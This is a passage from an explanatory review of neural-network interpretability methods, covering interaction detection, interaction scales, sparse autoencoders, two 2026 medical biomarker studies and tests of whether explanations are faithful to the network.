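Neural interaction detection avoids these runs, but its ranking still has to separate a few real pairs from a very large number of others. Tsang and colleagues tested it on artificial data with 1,000 features, where 950 pairs interacted and about 498,500 did not. Although its AUC of 0.984 was close to the maximum of 1, on average about 1.6% of the false pairs, or roughly 8,000, ranked above a true one.

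Newer methods assume that only a few combinations matter. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, explain a language model's output by hiding different sets of words and observing how the output changes. They write the output as a sum of terms, one for each combination of words. Each term counts positively when an even number of its words are hidden and negatively when an odd number are. (For the example function, the pair's term is (9 − 2 − 3 + 0)/4 = 1, a quarter of the interaction.)

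A text of 1,000 words has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible terms, one for each combination of words, but SPEX assumes that nearly all are close to zero. It hides words in patterns that sort the terms into groups, and it measures only each group's total. If a group contains just one large term, hiding further sets of words flips that term's sign in a pattern that identifies the words involved. Error-correcting codes use the same calculation to recover a message from a noisy line.

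SPEX handles about 1,000 features, compared with about 20 for earlier methods that list every combination. It reproduced the models' outputs on partly hidden inputs up to 20% more faithfully than single-feature attributions. For one question whose answer depended on 3 of 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction it found was between those three. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the method can fail if many combinations matter, and that it needs many runs, about 20,000 for an input with 100 features.

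Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduced the number of runs about tenfold with no loss of faithfulness. They had noticed that when a set of words had one of the largest terms, more than 80% of the sets made by dropping one word did too. Boosted trees learn this kind of structure well, so ProxySPEX trains them to imitate the language model on partly hidden inputs, then extracts the interactions from the trees. On inputs with up to 512 words, it was about 15% to 25% more faithful than a weighted sum of single words.

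The staircase lamp is an exception to this rule, because the pair of switches has a large term even though neither switch has a term of its own. A tree splits on one feature at a time, and neither switch improves its predictions until it has split on the other. ProxySPEX may therefore miss features that matter only in combination, which are the most important ones for this kind of search to find.

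*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) presents ProxySHAP, which also approximates the model with trees but calculates the trees' interactions exactly and much faster. It can then estimate the trees' errors and correct for them. Across 54 data sets, it had lower errors than ProxySPEX, often by orders of magnitude, and it worked with more than 1,000 features.

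The correction is practical mainly for small problems. Thies and colleagues recommend it when there are fewer than 30 features, or when the number of runs is far larger than n^(k−1), where n is the number of features and k is the number in each combination. For triples among 1,000 features, that means far more than a million runs. Without the correction, the result describes the trees and may miss the same combinations that ProxySPEX misses. The largest tests on tables also used tree-based models, which may have favoured a tree-based method. However, ProxySHAP kept its lead in smaller tests with language and image models.

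### An interaction depends on the scale

A network that predicts a yes-or-no outcome usually adds up its evidence as log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and then uses the sigmoid to turn the total into a probability p. Suppose each of two features triples the odds, whether or not the other is present. Their effects on the log-odds simply add, so the interaction on that scale is zero. On the probability scale it isn't:

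| Neither feature | One feature | Both features | Interaction in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 | +0.10 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 | −0.10 |

The same two effects seem to reinforce each other when the initial risk is low and interfere with each other when it is high, entirely because of the sigmoid's shape. Researchers who report an interaction should therefore say whether they measured it before or after the sigmoid.

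In real data, too, the sign of an interaction can depend on the scale. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) discusses a study in which the risk of lung cancer was 0.11% for people exposed to neither smoking nor asbestos, 0.67% with asbestos only, 0.95% with smoking only and 4.50% with both. On the probability scale, the interaction is 4.50 − 0.95 − 0.67 + 0.11 = +2.99 percentage points. On a ratio scale it is negative, because the risk with both would have been about 5.8% if each factor had multiplied the risk by the same amount with or without the other. When both factors affect the outcome, there is always an interaction on at least one of these two scales.

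VanderWeele and Knol recommend choosing the scale to suit the purpose. If asbestos causes the extra cancers, removing it would prevent about 36 cases per 1,000 smokers and 6 per 1,000 non-smokers. The difference in probability is therefore the right scale for deciding which homes to clear first. Ranking by risk ratio would wrongly put non-smokers' homes first, because asbestos multiplies the risk by 6.1 in non-smokers and only 4.7 in smokers.

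An interaction appears on every scale if the effect reverses direction between groups. In a breast cancer trial, women under 50 with low levels of progesterone receptors did better without the drug tamoxifen, while all other groups did better with it. Because no change of scale can remove a reversal, it is stronger evidence of a real pattern than a difference in the size of the effect.

### When an interaction shows that causes act together

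Even an interaction that holds up in new data doesn't prove that two causes act together. Both features may stand in for a confounder, or the interaction may appear only with a certain scale or cut-off. For example, *Joint association and interaction of lipoprotein(a) and hyperuricemia with long-term outcomes*, a study of heart patients, found that two substances in the blood interacted on the additive scale but not the multiplicative scale. When the researchers raised the threshold for a high level of one of them, only one of their three additive measures remained statistically significant. They describe the result as statistical evidence of extra risk, not proof of a biological interaction.

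VanderWeele and Knol give a stricter test. Let p11 be the risk with both factors, p10 and p01 the risks with one, and p00 the risk with neither. If there is no confounding of either factor and

p11 − p10 − p01 > 0

then some people would develop the disease if exposed to both factors but not if exposed to only one. The test leaves out p00, which makes it harder to pass than the ordinary check for a positive interaction. The ordinary check is enough only if neither factor ever prevents the disease in anyone, which the data cannot confirm.

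The smoking and asbestos figures pass the stricter test, since 4.50 − 0.95 − 0.67 = 2.88. The risks in the first row of the table above have a positive interaction of 0.10, but 0.50 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, so they don't show that anyone needs both factors to develop the disease.

### Models built to be readable

Instead of searching a finished network for interactions, a researcher can train a model that displays them. A generalized additive model with pairwise terms has the form

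prediction = b + Σ fi(xi) + Σ fij(xi, xj)

For yes-or-no outcomes, the sum gives the log-odds. One can plot each fi as a curve and each fij as a heat map. The best-known version, the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) from Microsoft Research, builds these functions from boosted trees. *FlagGAM* (2026) describes several alternatives, including neural additive models, which use a separate small network for each feature. A plot from such a model can reveal a suspicious pattern at once, as when asthma seemed to protect pneumonia patients.

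The plots can still be misleading, even when the model's predictions are exactly right. If all four combinations of x1 and x2 are equally common, the single-feature curves that best fit the example function rise by 4 and 5 instead of 2 and 3, because each includes half of the joint term. The pair's surface contains only the remainder, which is +1 when the features are equal and −1 when they differ. Someone who looked only at the curve for x1 would think x1 always adds 4, but it adds 2 when x2 = 0 and 6 when x2 = 1.

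Readable models often lose very little accuracy on ordinary tables of data. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) cites earlier work in which EBMs were about as accurate as random forests and XGBoost, two widely used tree methods. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026), an EBM with interactions taken from a foundation model had a better average rank than XGBoost on a collection of regression data sets, though ranks don't show how large the differences were. Some comparisons also put the readable model at a disadvantage. *Revisiting Chebyshev Polynomial and Anisotropic RBF Models for Tabular Regression* (2026) switched off the EBM's pairwise terms to save computing time, and notes that this may understate its performance.

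Tsang and colleagues measured the gap more directly. They started with a model made only of single-feature curves, then added the interactions they had found in a neural network until the model predicted about as well as the network.

| Data set | Features | Interactions added | Average features per interaction | Share of the network's advantage recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California house prices | 8 | 2 | 2.0 | 99% |
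| Bicycle rentals | 12 | 12 | 4.7 | 99% |
| Higgs boson detection | 30 | 11 | 4.0 | 98% |
| Letter recognition | 16 | 1 | 16 | 101% |

For house prices, two pairs of features were enough, and the more important pair, latitude and longitude, can be drawn as a map. The other data sets needed interactions among four or more features on average, which curves and heat maps cannot display. In letter recognition, the single interaction involved all 16 features, so the model matched the network's accuracy but was no easier to read.

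## Reading the network's internal features

The methods so far describe a network in terms of its inputs, which works well when each input means something by itself, as a patient's age does. A pixel has no such fixed meaning, because the same pixel may show lung in one X-ray and rib in the next. DNA letters raise the same problem. Suppose a network receives a DNA fragment as a string of letters and responds to the fragment's length. Length is a property of the whole string, so an attribution method would spread the credit over a hundred or more letters, and a researcher looking at the scores would have little reason to think of length. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies a model of protein structure, notes that the inputs and outputs of biological models are hard for people to interpret.

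If the network uses length, though, it has to compute something like length. Researchers can look for such quantities in the activity of the hidden layers.

### Testing for a known property

A **probe** is a small model that reads a chosen property from a network's internal activity. The researcher runs the network on cases with a known value of the property, records the numbers h1 to hn that one layer produces for each case, and fits a weighted sum:

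predicted length = b + w1·h1 + w2·h2 + … + wn·hn

The network's own weights stay fixed while the probe is trained. If the probe accurately predicts a property from a layer's activations on held-out cases, that property can be recovered from a weighted sum of those activations. The simple models that identified a patient's hospital from embeddings were probes.

A successful probe shows that information is present, but doesn't show that the network uses it. For example, a layer might have two units, where h1 is the length of a DNA fragment and h2 is the share of its letters that carry a methyl group (a small chemical tag). If the network's output is 3·h1 + 0·h2, a probe can read both properties perfectly, but the output depends only on length. This is likely in foundation models, because training on broad data gives them information that a single task may not need.

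When a probe fails to find a property, the information may also be present in a form the probe cannot extract. For example, the positions of a staircase lamp's two switches determine whether it is on, but the answer cannot be computed as a weighted sum of those positions. Probes also need labelled examples, so they can only find properties that someone has already thought of.

### Finding internal features without labels

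Without labels, a researcher could examine a layer's units one by one, but a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. Suppose a network represents three properties as directions in a layer of two units: A is (1, 0), B is (−0.6, 0.8) and C is (−0.6, −0.8). A value of −1.2 in the first unit could come from B or C. But if only one property is present at a time, the pair (−1.2, 1.6) can only be B at strength 2.

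A **sparse autoencoder** is a second network that learns such directions from the activity itself. It rewrites the activity h as a list z of internal features, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild h from that list:

z = TopK(W_enc·(h − c) + b)

ĥ = W_dec·z + c

TopK keeps the K largest values and sets the rest to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one internal feature, and b and c are constants learned in training. The objective is to make the rebuilt activity as close as possible to the original:

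loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖² over all cases

where ‖h − ĥ‖² is the sum of the squared differences. In the example, let the encoder and decoder both use the directions A, B and C, with K = 1 and the constants at zero. For h = (−1.2, 1.6), the encoder computes −1.2, 2 and −0.56. TopK keeps only the 2, and the decoder returns (−1.2, 1.6), so the loss is zero.

The autoencoder needs a limit on active features because, with enough features and no limit, it could copy h. *A gene informed benchmark for BioScoring of pathology foundation models* (2026) uses a version called BatchTopK, which applies the limit to a whole batch of cases, so that a complicated case can use more features than a simple one. It also adds a loss term that trains long-inactive features to reconstruct what the other features fail to reconstruct.

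The objective does not require an internal feature to mean anything to a biologist. One property may be split across several narrow features, and two properties that usually occur together may be combined in one. The researcher has to look at the cases that activate a feature and work out what they share. Sparse autoencoders also tend to do worse than probes at detecting a known property, according to *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*. Unlike probes, they can find properties that nobody has labelled.

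Finding an internal feature does not show that a prediction depends on it. To find out whether it does, a researcher can apply attribution methods to the features, or remove a feature and measure what changes. *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov, 2026) uses removal to study two models of gene expression.

### Microscope AI

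Microscope AI is the idea of learning about the world by studying a predictor's internals. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described it in a 2019 post, *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, and credited it to Chris Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI. People would train a model only to predict, study what it had learned, and use that knowledge to make their own decisions. Olah illustrates the idea by contrasting Google Translate, which supplies translations, with an imaginary interface to all the linguistic knowledge inside it. The idea is attractive for safety because a model used this way takes no actions in the world.

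According to Hubinger, Olah himself thought microscopes were unlikely to compete with AI systems that act. He also expected internal features to become clearer as models improved, but to resemble human concepts less once models passed roughly human level. If so, some of the features most worth discovering would be among the hardest to name.

The post also quotes Olah's view that understanding a model requires understanding its data. This link appeals to scientists but also makes their work harder, because a hospital's data reflect its equipment and procedures as well as its patients' diseases. Two medical studies from 2026 show how far the approach can get.

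### DNA fragments and Alzheimer's disease

Dying cells release short pieces of DNA into the blood. The company Prima Mente trained a foundation model called Pleiades on human DNA and its methylation, the pattern of methyl groups that helps control which genes are active. It then trained a classifier to detect Alzheimer's disease from the model's embeddings of DNA in blood samples from 81 people, about half of whom had the disease. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, published with Prima Mente in January 2026, describes an attempt to find out how the classifier worked. Earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to methylation, so the team expected the classifier to rely mainly on methylation.

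The first probes, on the last layer of Pleiades, could read a fragment's methylation and length accurately, but were less successful at reading where in the genome it came from. Methylation and length were therefore both available to the classifier.

Next, the team trained a BatchTopK autoencoder on the same layer and used gradients to measure how much each feature contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length. Unlike the probes, this step examines what information the classifier uses. However, a feature that correlates with length may respond to something else that varies with length.

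The team then built a simple model that did not need Pleiades. They took seven measures of length, such as the average and the share of very short fragments, in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 7 × 354 = 2,478 candidates. They ran a selection procedure on 100 random resamples of the training data and kept the 11 measures that it chose at least 90 times. Resampling removes some lucky finds but not all, because every resample comes from the same 81 people. The better test was a separate group of 25 people, on whom Goodfire compared logistic regressions using different kinds of measures:

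| Measures used | AUC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Cell types the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

The intervals are wide because the test set has only 25 people. If 12 of them were patients, each patient would account for a twelfth of the pairs used to calculate the AUC, so changing one patient's score could move the AUC by 0.08. Length probably carries some information about the diagnosis, but the intervals overlap too much to show that it works better than the known markers.

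The final model scored 0.51 on data from people with and without Parkinson's disease. Goodfire takes this as a sign that the pattern is specific to Alzheimer's and not common to all degenerative brain diseases. But a model that failed to transfer for technical reasons would produce the same score.

The simple model's success is also weaker evidence about Pleiades than it may seem, because the team selected the 11 measures for how well they separated patients from controls, not for how well they reproduced the classifier's predictions. The 0.78 is therefore evidence about what predicts the disease. The evidence about what the classifier uses comes from the nine internal features.

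Goodfire acknowledges that interpretability shows which features drive predictions, "not whether those features reflect underlying disease biology or artifacts of data collection". Such artefacts are a serious possibility here, because the type of blood tube, the delay before processing and the storage temperature can all affect the DNA fragments in a sample (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Circulating Cell-free DNA Fragmentomics Detection and Beyond*). Goodfire reduced this risk by ranking the 354 regions against one another within each person, so the ranks would stay the same if poor handling shortened the fragments in every region equally. But a delay can also add DNA from white blood cells. Because methylation in these regions differs between cell types, the extra DNA could change some regions more than others.

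Some evidence already linked fragment length to Alzheimer's. Liu and colleagues describe an earlier exploratory study in which patients had less DNA at two common lengths, about 166 and 500 base pairs (the units of length for double-stranded DNA). *Advancing Personalized Medicine in Alzheimer’s Disease*, however, reports no significant difference in median length between 35 patients (167 base pairs) and 35 controls (165). These two results and Goodfire's are compatible, because a median over all fragments can hide differences at particular lengths or in particular regions. Goodfire added a systematic search by region, prompted by the network's internal features.

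Both companies have an interest in the result. Prima Mente developed Pleiades, and Goodfire sells the interpretability tools and presents the work on its website as a customer story, *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection*. Goodfire said in January 2026 that validation in larger groups was under way, and the biotechnology news outlet GEN reported in February that Prima Mente was following people over time with blood and brain tissue samples. Neither company appears to have published a larger validation by early December 2026.

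### Glyph and the search for disease markers

Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Glyph*, searched much more broadly, using records from 41,628 patients who had abdominal CT scans. Three foundation models turned the scans, radiologists' reports and laboratory results into embeddings. For each type of data, the team trained a sparse autoencoder on patients from Stanford's main hospital, with 40 features active at a time. The autoencoders produced 4,285 internal features: 3,315 from reports, 627 from laboratory results and 343 from images.

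They then tested every internal feature against 141 diseases that doctors first recorded one to four years after the scan. Each test fitted a logistic regression with a single input:

log-odds of the disease = a + β × activity of the internal feature

With activity measured in standard deviations, exp(β) is the odds ratio, the factor by which the odds of the disease are multiplied when activity rises by one standard deviation. There were 4,285 × 141 = 604,185 such tests. Even if no internal feature were related to any disease, about 30,000 tests would pass the usual threshold of p < 0.05 by chance.

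Holland and colleagues therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests:

0.05 / 604,185 = 0.000000083

The chance of at least one false positive cannot exceed the sum of the chances for the separate tests, which is now 604,185 × 0.000000083 = 0.05. At this threshold, the analysis found 4,463 associations with an odds ratio above 1, involving 397 internal features. But the guarantee depends on accurate p-values. The analysis treated every scan as independent, although the 20,391 Stanford scans came from only 14,652 patients. Repeated scans of one person add less information than scans of different people, so some of the p-values are probably too small.

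#### Replication in other patients

The team applied the same autoencoders, without retraining, to three groups of held-out patients. They counted an association as replicated if it had the same direction and passed a less strict correction, which aims to keep false positives to 5% of the associations that pass.

| Held-out group | Patients | Associations tested | Replicated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same hospital | 3,667 | 4,463 | 69.3% |
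| Community hospital | 17,224 | 4,463 | 74.3% |
| Mayo Clinic, in another state | 6,085 | 3,109 | 54.7% |

The Mayo figure covers only images and reports, because too few patients there had laboratory results. The community hospital had the highest rate, probably because its larger group made weak associations easier to detect. A failure to replicate in a smaller group is therefore not strong evidence that an association was false.

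Many of the associations were already known. For example, an internal feature for cirrhosis (scarring of the liver) predicted later liver cancer in all four groups, with odds ratios from 1.64 to 2.55. Others were less familiar. One image feature predicted later sepsis, and when radiologists looked at the scans that activated it, they saw severely swollen, fluid-filled loops of bowel. Radiologists had not consistently mentioned this swelling in their reports.

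The search also missed cholesterol, an established contributor to heart disease. The internal features for abnormal cholesterol were not major predictors of the disease in these patients. Holland and colleagues suggest that widespread use of statins, which lower cholesterol, may be the reason.

#### Comparison with published markers

To test whether the internal features added anything to existing knowledge, the team used an AI agent to screen 342,647 papers on 21 outcomes. The agent identified 411 published markers that the team could reconstruct from its own data. Using only the Stanford patients, the team then chose up to ten internal features and ten published markers for each outcome. In held-out patients, 64.8% of the associations with internal features replicated, compared with 41.2% of those with published markers. The median adjusted odds ratio was 1.31 for internal features and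 1.16 for published markers.

The comparison favored the internal features. The best ten were chosen from hundreds of internal features but only about 20 published markers per outcome, and the best ten of a larger set will usually be stronger. Some published markers were also only approximations of the originals. For a doctor, it is more useful to know how much the internal features add to all the published markers together. Adding them raised the average AUC from 0.749 to 0.774, with a larger gain for sepsis (0.673 to 0.706) and no significant gain for dementia or Alzheimer's disease.

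#### Adjustment for measured confounders

Sick patients tend to have many abnormal findings and many later diagnoses, so an internal feature may predict a disease only because it reflects general illness. For each association between a feature and a disease, Holland and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, race, body mass index, smoking, alcohol use and up to ten other internal features that predicted the same disease. They used flexible models to estimate how these variables relate to the disease and to the feature, then tested whether the variation in the feature that these variables didn't explain still predicted the disease.

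Only 1,198 of the 4,463 associations (26.8%) remained in the Stanford patients. An internal feature for ascites, a build-up of fluid in the abdomen, lost 54 of its 68 associations. This makes medical sense because cirrhosis can cause both ascites and liver cancer. The cirrhosis feature kept six of its nine associations with liver diseases.

The most persistent internal feature, which nobody could fully explain, came from the images and predicted 96 of the 141 diseases before adjustment and 52 after. The team blocked out parts of 15 scans and traced the feature's activity mainly to the liver, the spleen, nearby veins and the first part of the small intestine. It correlated with earlier removal of the gallbladder, but that did not account for its associations. Holland and colleagues suggest that it may be a previously unrecognised sign of disease risk.

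A feature that still predicts an outcome after adjustment is not necessarily a cause. To avoid adjusting for consequences of the feature being tested, the team adjusted only for internal features whose correlation with it was below 0.35. They chose this cut-off by inspection, and the results were sensitive to it. For example, an enlarged spleen still predicted liver cancer after the automatic adjustment, but the cut-off had excluded liver disease from the list of confounders. When the team added cirrhosis and related findings by hand, the association weakened.

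### What the two studies establish

The Alzheimer's study traced one classifier's diagnoses to nine internal features, which gives some evidence about what that network uses. Glyph's main analysis instead treats each internal feature as a new medical measurement and tests it directly against later diagnoses. An association found this way does not show that any disease predictor relies on the feature.

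Glyph provides much stronger evidence about prediction. Thousands of its associations held up in large groups of new patients, while the evidence for fragment length comes from 25 people. Glyph's developers are also reporting on their own method, but they have released the software and the trained autoencoders, so other hospitals can repeat the tests on their own patients.

Neither study establishes a cause, although Glyph went further in checking alternative explanations. Its adjustment eliminated nearly three-quarters of the associations that had passed a very strict statistical threshold, including many that had replicated at other hospitals. In the Alzheimer's study, the patients and controls in the training group were similar in age and sex, but differences in how clinics handled their blood could still explain the pattern.

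## Testing whether an explanation describes the network

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the network computes, whether or not the pattern the network learned is true of the world. People tend to accept an explanation that agrees with what they already know about the subject, but the network may have used something else.

*Prediction-to-Pathway Tracing* (Grundy, December 2026) shows how little that agreement can prove. Grundy trained a network to distinguish 33 types of tumour by the activity of 60,660 genes, and it classified 93.1% of the test samples correctly. Grundy then ranked the genes for each tumour type by gradient × input, an attribution that multiplies a gene's slope by its measured activity (its expression). The top genes included well-known markers such as ALB, which encodes a protein the liver makes in large amounts, and KLK3, which encodes the protein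 measured in PSA tests for prostate cancer.

Biologists often check such a list by looking for overlaps with gene sets from earlier experiments. Grundy's top genes had 54 significant associations with sets of genes that respond to a known disturbance, such as a drug, compared with an average of 14.9 for random genes with similar expression. These associations don't confirm that the network had learned real biology, because Grundy also found significant associations, again with the right tissues, when ranking genes by their mean expression or by the attributions of untrained networks. Neither ranking reflects anything the classifier had learned. The associations show that the listed genes are related to the tissue, which would be true whichever genes the classifier used.

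### Randomise the weights

If an explanation looks the same for a trained network and an untrained one, it cannot describe what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this idea into a standard test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output, and compared the saliency maps before and after. They also trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorised over 95% of the training images but did no better than chance on new ones, so a map that stays the same after shuffling does not reflect how images relate to their labels.

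Plain gradients changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation produces cleaner maps by setting negative slopes to zero at each ReLU, but its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. They closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a fixed filter that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no network. Such a map can outline the bird in a photograph and look like a good explanation of why the network answered "bird".

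After Adebayo and colleagues randomised several layers, the bird was still visible in the integrated gradients map, but the signs of the attributions were scrambled, and the correlation between the signed maps was close to zero. The bird remained visible because integrated gradients, like gradient × input, multiplies by the input, so large input values tend to get large attributions whatever the weights are. If one gene has a value of 10 and another a value of 1, and their slopes are drawn at random from the same normal distribution centred on zero, the first gene gets the larger attribution, ignoring sign, 94% of the time. This probably explains why Grundy got sensible markers from untrained networks, since albumin is abundant in liver samples. Plain saliency, which leaves out the multiplication, produced no significant associations.

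Later work showed that the test is less conclusive than it first seemed. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that many test images contain only one object, so even a random network may highlight the right place. They deleted the bottom half of some handwritten digits and trained a network to recognise which images were incomplete. On this task, guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for the trained and random networks.

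Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two further problems with the randomisation test. First, a map of pure noise scores very well because it has nothing in common with the next map of pure noise. Second, a faithful map should stay partly the same when only the upper layers are randomised. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them cannot, so the map should not highlight the lake before or after randomisation. Binder and colleagues also blurred parts of the image and measured the effect on the output. Guided backpropagation did better than plain gradients on this test, although it had done worse on the randomisation test.

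Sarpong and Commey call the randomisation checks necessary but not sufficient. That is reasonable if "necessary" means that an explanation must depend on the weights somehow, but that requirement doesn't justify ranking methods by how much their maps change when the weights are randomised.

Models with random weights are also a useful control for internal features. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. In many settings, their features scored about as well on automatic measures of interpretability as features from trained models. Being able to describe an internal feature in words is therefore weak evidence that the network learned it.

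### Compare with a trivial ranking

A trivial ranking is one a researcher could produce without the network, such as random order, mean expression for genes or an edge filter for images. A ranking from the network should do better than the strongest of these, and random order is usually the weakest. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) reports that, across 30 series of sales figures, hiding inputs in order of attribution made forecasts worse much faster than hiding them in random order. This shows that the attributions carry some information about the model, but not that they are better than a simple rule, such as hiding the most recent sales first.

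Grundy's results show how much the choice of control matters. The 54 associations look impressive compared with random genes, but much less so given that mean expression also produces associations above the random level. A gene list therefore needs to outperform mean expression, not just random genes.

### Remove or replace the top features

A more direct test is to change the top-ranked features and see how the output responds. Grundy replaced the top ten genes for each tumour type and measured how much the classification margin fell. This margin is roughly how far the network's score for the right type exceeds its scores for the others, in logits (the scores before the network converts them into probabilities).

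| Ranking used to choose the ten genes | Fall in the margin |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, trained network | 29.3 |
| Gradient × input, trained network | 28.6 |
| Attributions from an untrained network | 19.9 |
| Mean expression | 17.1 |
| Plain saliency | less than 1 |
| Random genes with similar expression | less than 1 |

Unlike the gene-set associations, this test separates the trained attributions from the controls. The gap of 8.7 logits between 28.6 and 19.9 is large, equivalent to a factor of about 6,000 in the odds of one tumour type against another. But the untrained network's ranking still achieved 70% of the effect, so much of what the attributions found was available without the trained weights. Plain saliency probably did poorly because a gene can have a steep slope but vary so little that replacing its value hardly affects the output.

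Like masked images, cases with replaced features may be unlike anything in the training data. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured this effect with a network that classified 76.68% of ordinary photographs correctly. When a random 90% of the pixels were replaced with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. But new networks trained on photographs altered in this way reached 63.53%. The altered photographs still contained most of the information needed to classify them, and the original network failed mainly because they were unlike the images it was trained on.

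Hooker and colleagues proposed removing the features an explanation ranks highest from every training and test image, then training a new network. They first tried this on artificial data with 4 informative features out of 16, ranked in the worst possible order, with the 12 useless features first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, which made the ranking look good, but with retraining it stayed level until all 12 useless features were gone. On three large collections of photographs, gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking on this test, although some methods that combine many noisy estimates did much better.

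As with masking, though, retraining no longer tests the original network. If the removed feature has an exact copy, the new network can use the copy, so accuracy won't fall even if the original network depended entirely on the removed feature. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that the new network may also learn from the positions of the missing pixels. A better way to study the original network is to keep its weights, replace the feature with plausible values, and compare the effect with that of controls that disturb the input about as much. Grundy's test used random genes with similar expression as controls.

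Copies cause another difficulty. Suppose a network computes

f = 0.6·max(A, B) + 0.4·C

and all three features equal 1, so the output is 1. One explanation names A as the most important feature and another names C. Setting features to 0 gives:

| Explanation | Output with only this feature | Output without this feature |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Keeping only feature A preserves more of the output than keeping only feature C, so A is the better explanation by sufficiency, which measures how much of the output the named features preserve on their own. But removing A changes nothing, because B takes its place, while removing C lowers the output by 0.4. C is therefore better by comprehensiveness, which measures how much the output falls when the named features are removed. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček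 and Biega, 2026) proves that these two measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders, and argues that researchers have to justify their choice of measure by what the explanation is for. For example, someone looking for a signal worth measuring might prefer sufficiency, while someone checking what would change a diagnosis might prefer comprehensiveness.

Two explanations can also get nearly the same score and still differ. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) tested three attribution methods on networks that plan delivery routes. Changing the stop each method ranked highest reversed the network's next decision at rates within two percentage points of one another, yet the methods emphasised different kinds of input.

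### Retrain with other random seeds

Grundy also compared gene lists from different networks using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of genes that two lists share by the number that appear in at least one of them. The index averaged 0.23 for networks with different random starting weights and 0.20 for different model configurations. At either average, two lists of ten genes would share only three or four.

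The lists can overlap little and still each be faithful to its own network, because networks can predict equally well while relying on different features, as with the two barometers. Researchers call this **model multiplicity**. Many genes differ in activity between liver and lung tumours, so two networks may rely on different ones.

An example with two near-duplicate inputs shows how far this can go. Let x1 and x2 be readings of the same quantity from two instruments, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and with a correlation of 0.99. The outcome is x1 plus independent noise with variance 1. Each network outputs a weighted average, w·x1 + (1 − w)·x2. The difference between the readings has variance 2 × (1 − 0.99) = 0.02, so the network's average squared error is

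1 + 0.02·(1 − w)²

Reliance is again the error after shuffling divided by the error before. The last column shuffles the two readings together, keeping each pair intact.

| Weight on x1 | Weight on x2 | Squared error | Reliance on x1 | Reliance on x2 | Reliance on the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.005 | 1.50 | 1.49 | 2.98 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.020 | 1.00 | 2.94 | 2.94 |

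The errors differ by at most 2%, which is too small a difference to detect reliably with 300 test cases. But a researcher who trained only the first network would report that x1 matters and x2 does not, and one who trained only the last would report the opposite.

Fisher and colleagues address this problem by proposing to report the lowest and highest reliance among good models. Among these weighted averages, reliance ranges from 1.00 to 3.00 for x1 and from 1.00 to 2.94 for x2, so a model can omit either one and still predict well. Reliance on the pair ranges only from 2.94 to 3.00, so no accurate model of this kind omits both. The researcher can then say that the quantity matters but that the data barely distinguish between the instruments.

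The practical version for neural networks is to train a few dozen from different seeds, keep those whose held-out loss is close to the best, and report the range for each feature and each group of correlated features. These ranges may be too narrow, because networks trained in the same way might all rely mainly on x1. Varying the architecture and training settings as well makes this less likely.

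### Plant a known signal

None of these tests compares an explanation with a known right answer, because nobody knows in advance what the network uses. A researcher can create a known answer by adding a signal to the data. Yona and Greenfeld added a rectangle or a circle to some images of digits, then trained one network to recognise the added shape and another to recognise the digit. Both were 99% accurate, so each must have used the relevant object. In the examples shown, plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the right object for each network.

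With gene data, a researcher could raise the recorded value of an otherwise uninformative gene in every sample of one tumour type, retrain the network, and see whether that gene reaches the top of the explanation's list. A network that already recognises the tumour may ignore the new signal, so the researcher should first check that removing it from test samples changes the predictions. Repeating the test with weaker signals shows what the explanation method is likely to miss.

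In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four types of sparse autoencoder on artificial network activity built from 3,200 known random directions. About 20 directions were active at a time, and some were active far more often than others. All four autoencoders accounted for about 71% of the variation in activity, but the best recovered only 43% of the directions and the other three recovered 7% to 9%. Those three included BatchTopK, the type used in the Alzheimer's study. Nearly all the recovered directions were common ones. Real networks may not represent properties as random directions, so these percentages may not carry over, but researchers looking for rare patterns should not assume that an autoencoder has found them.

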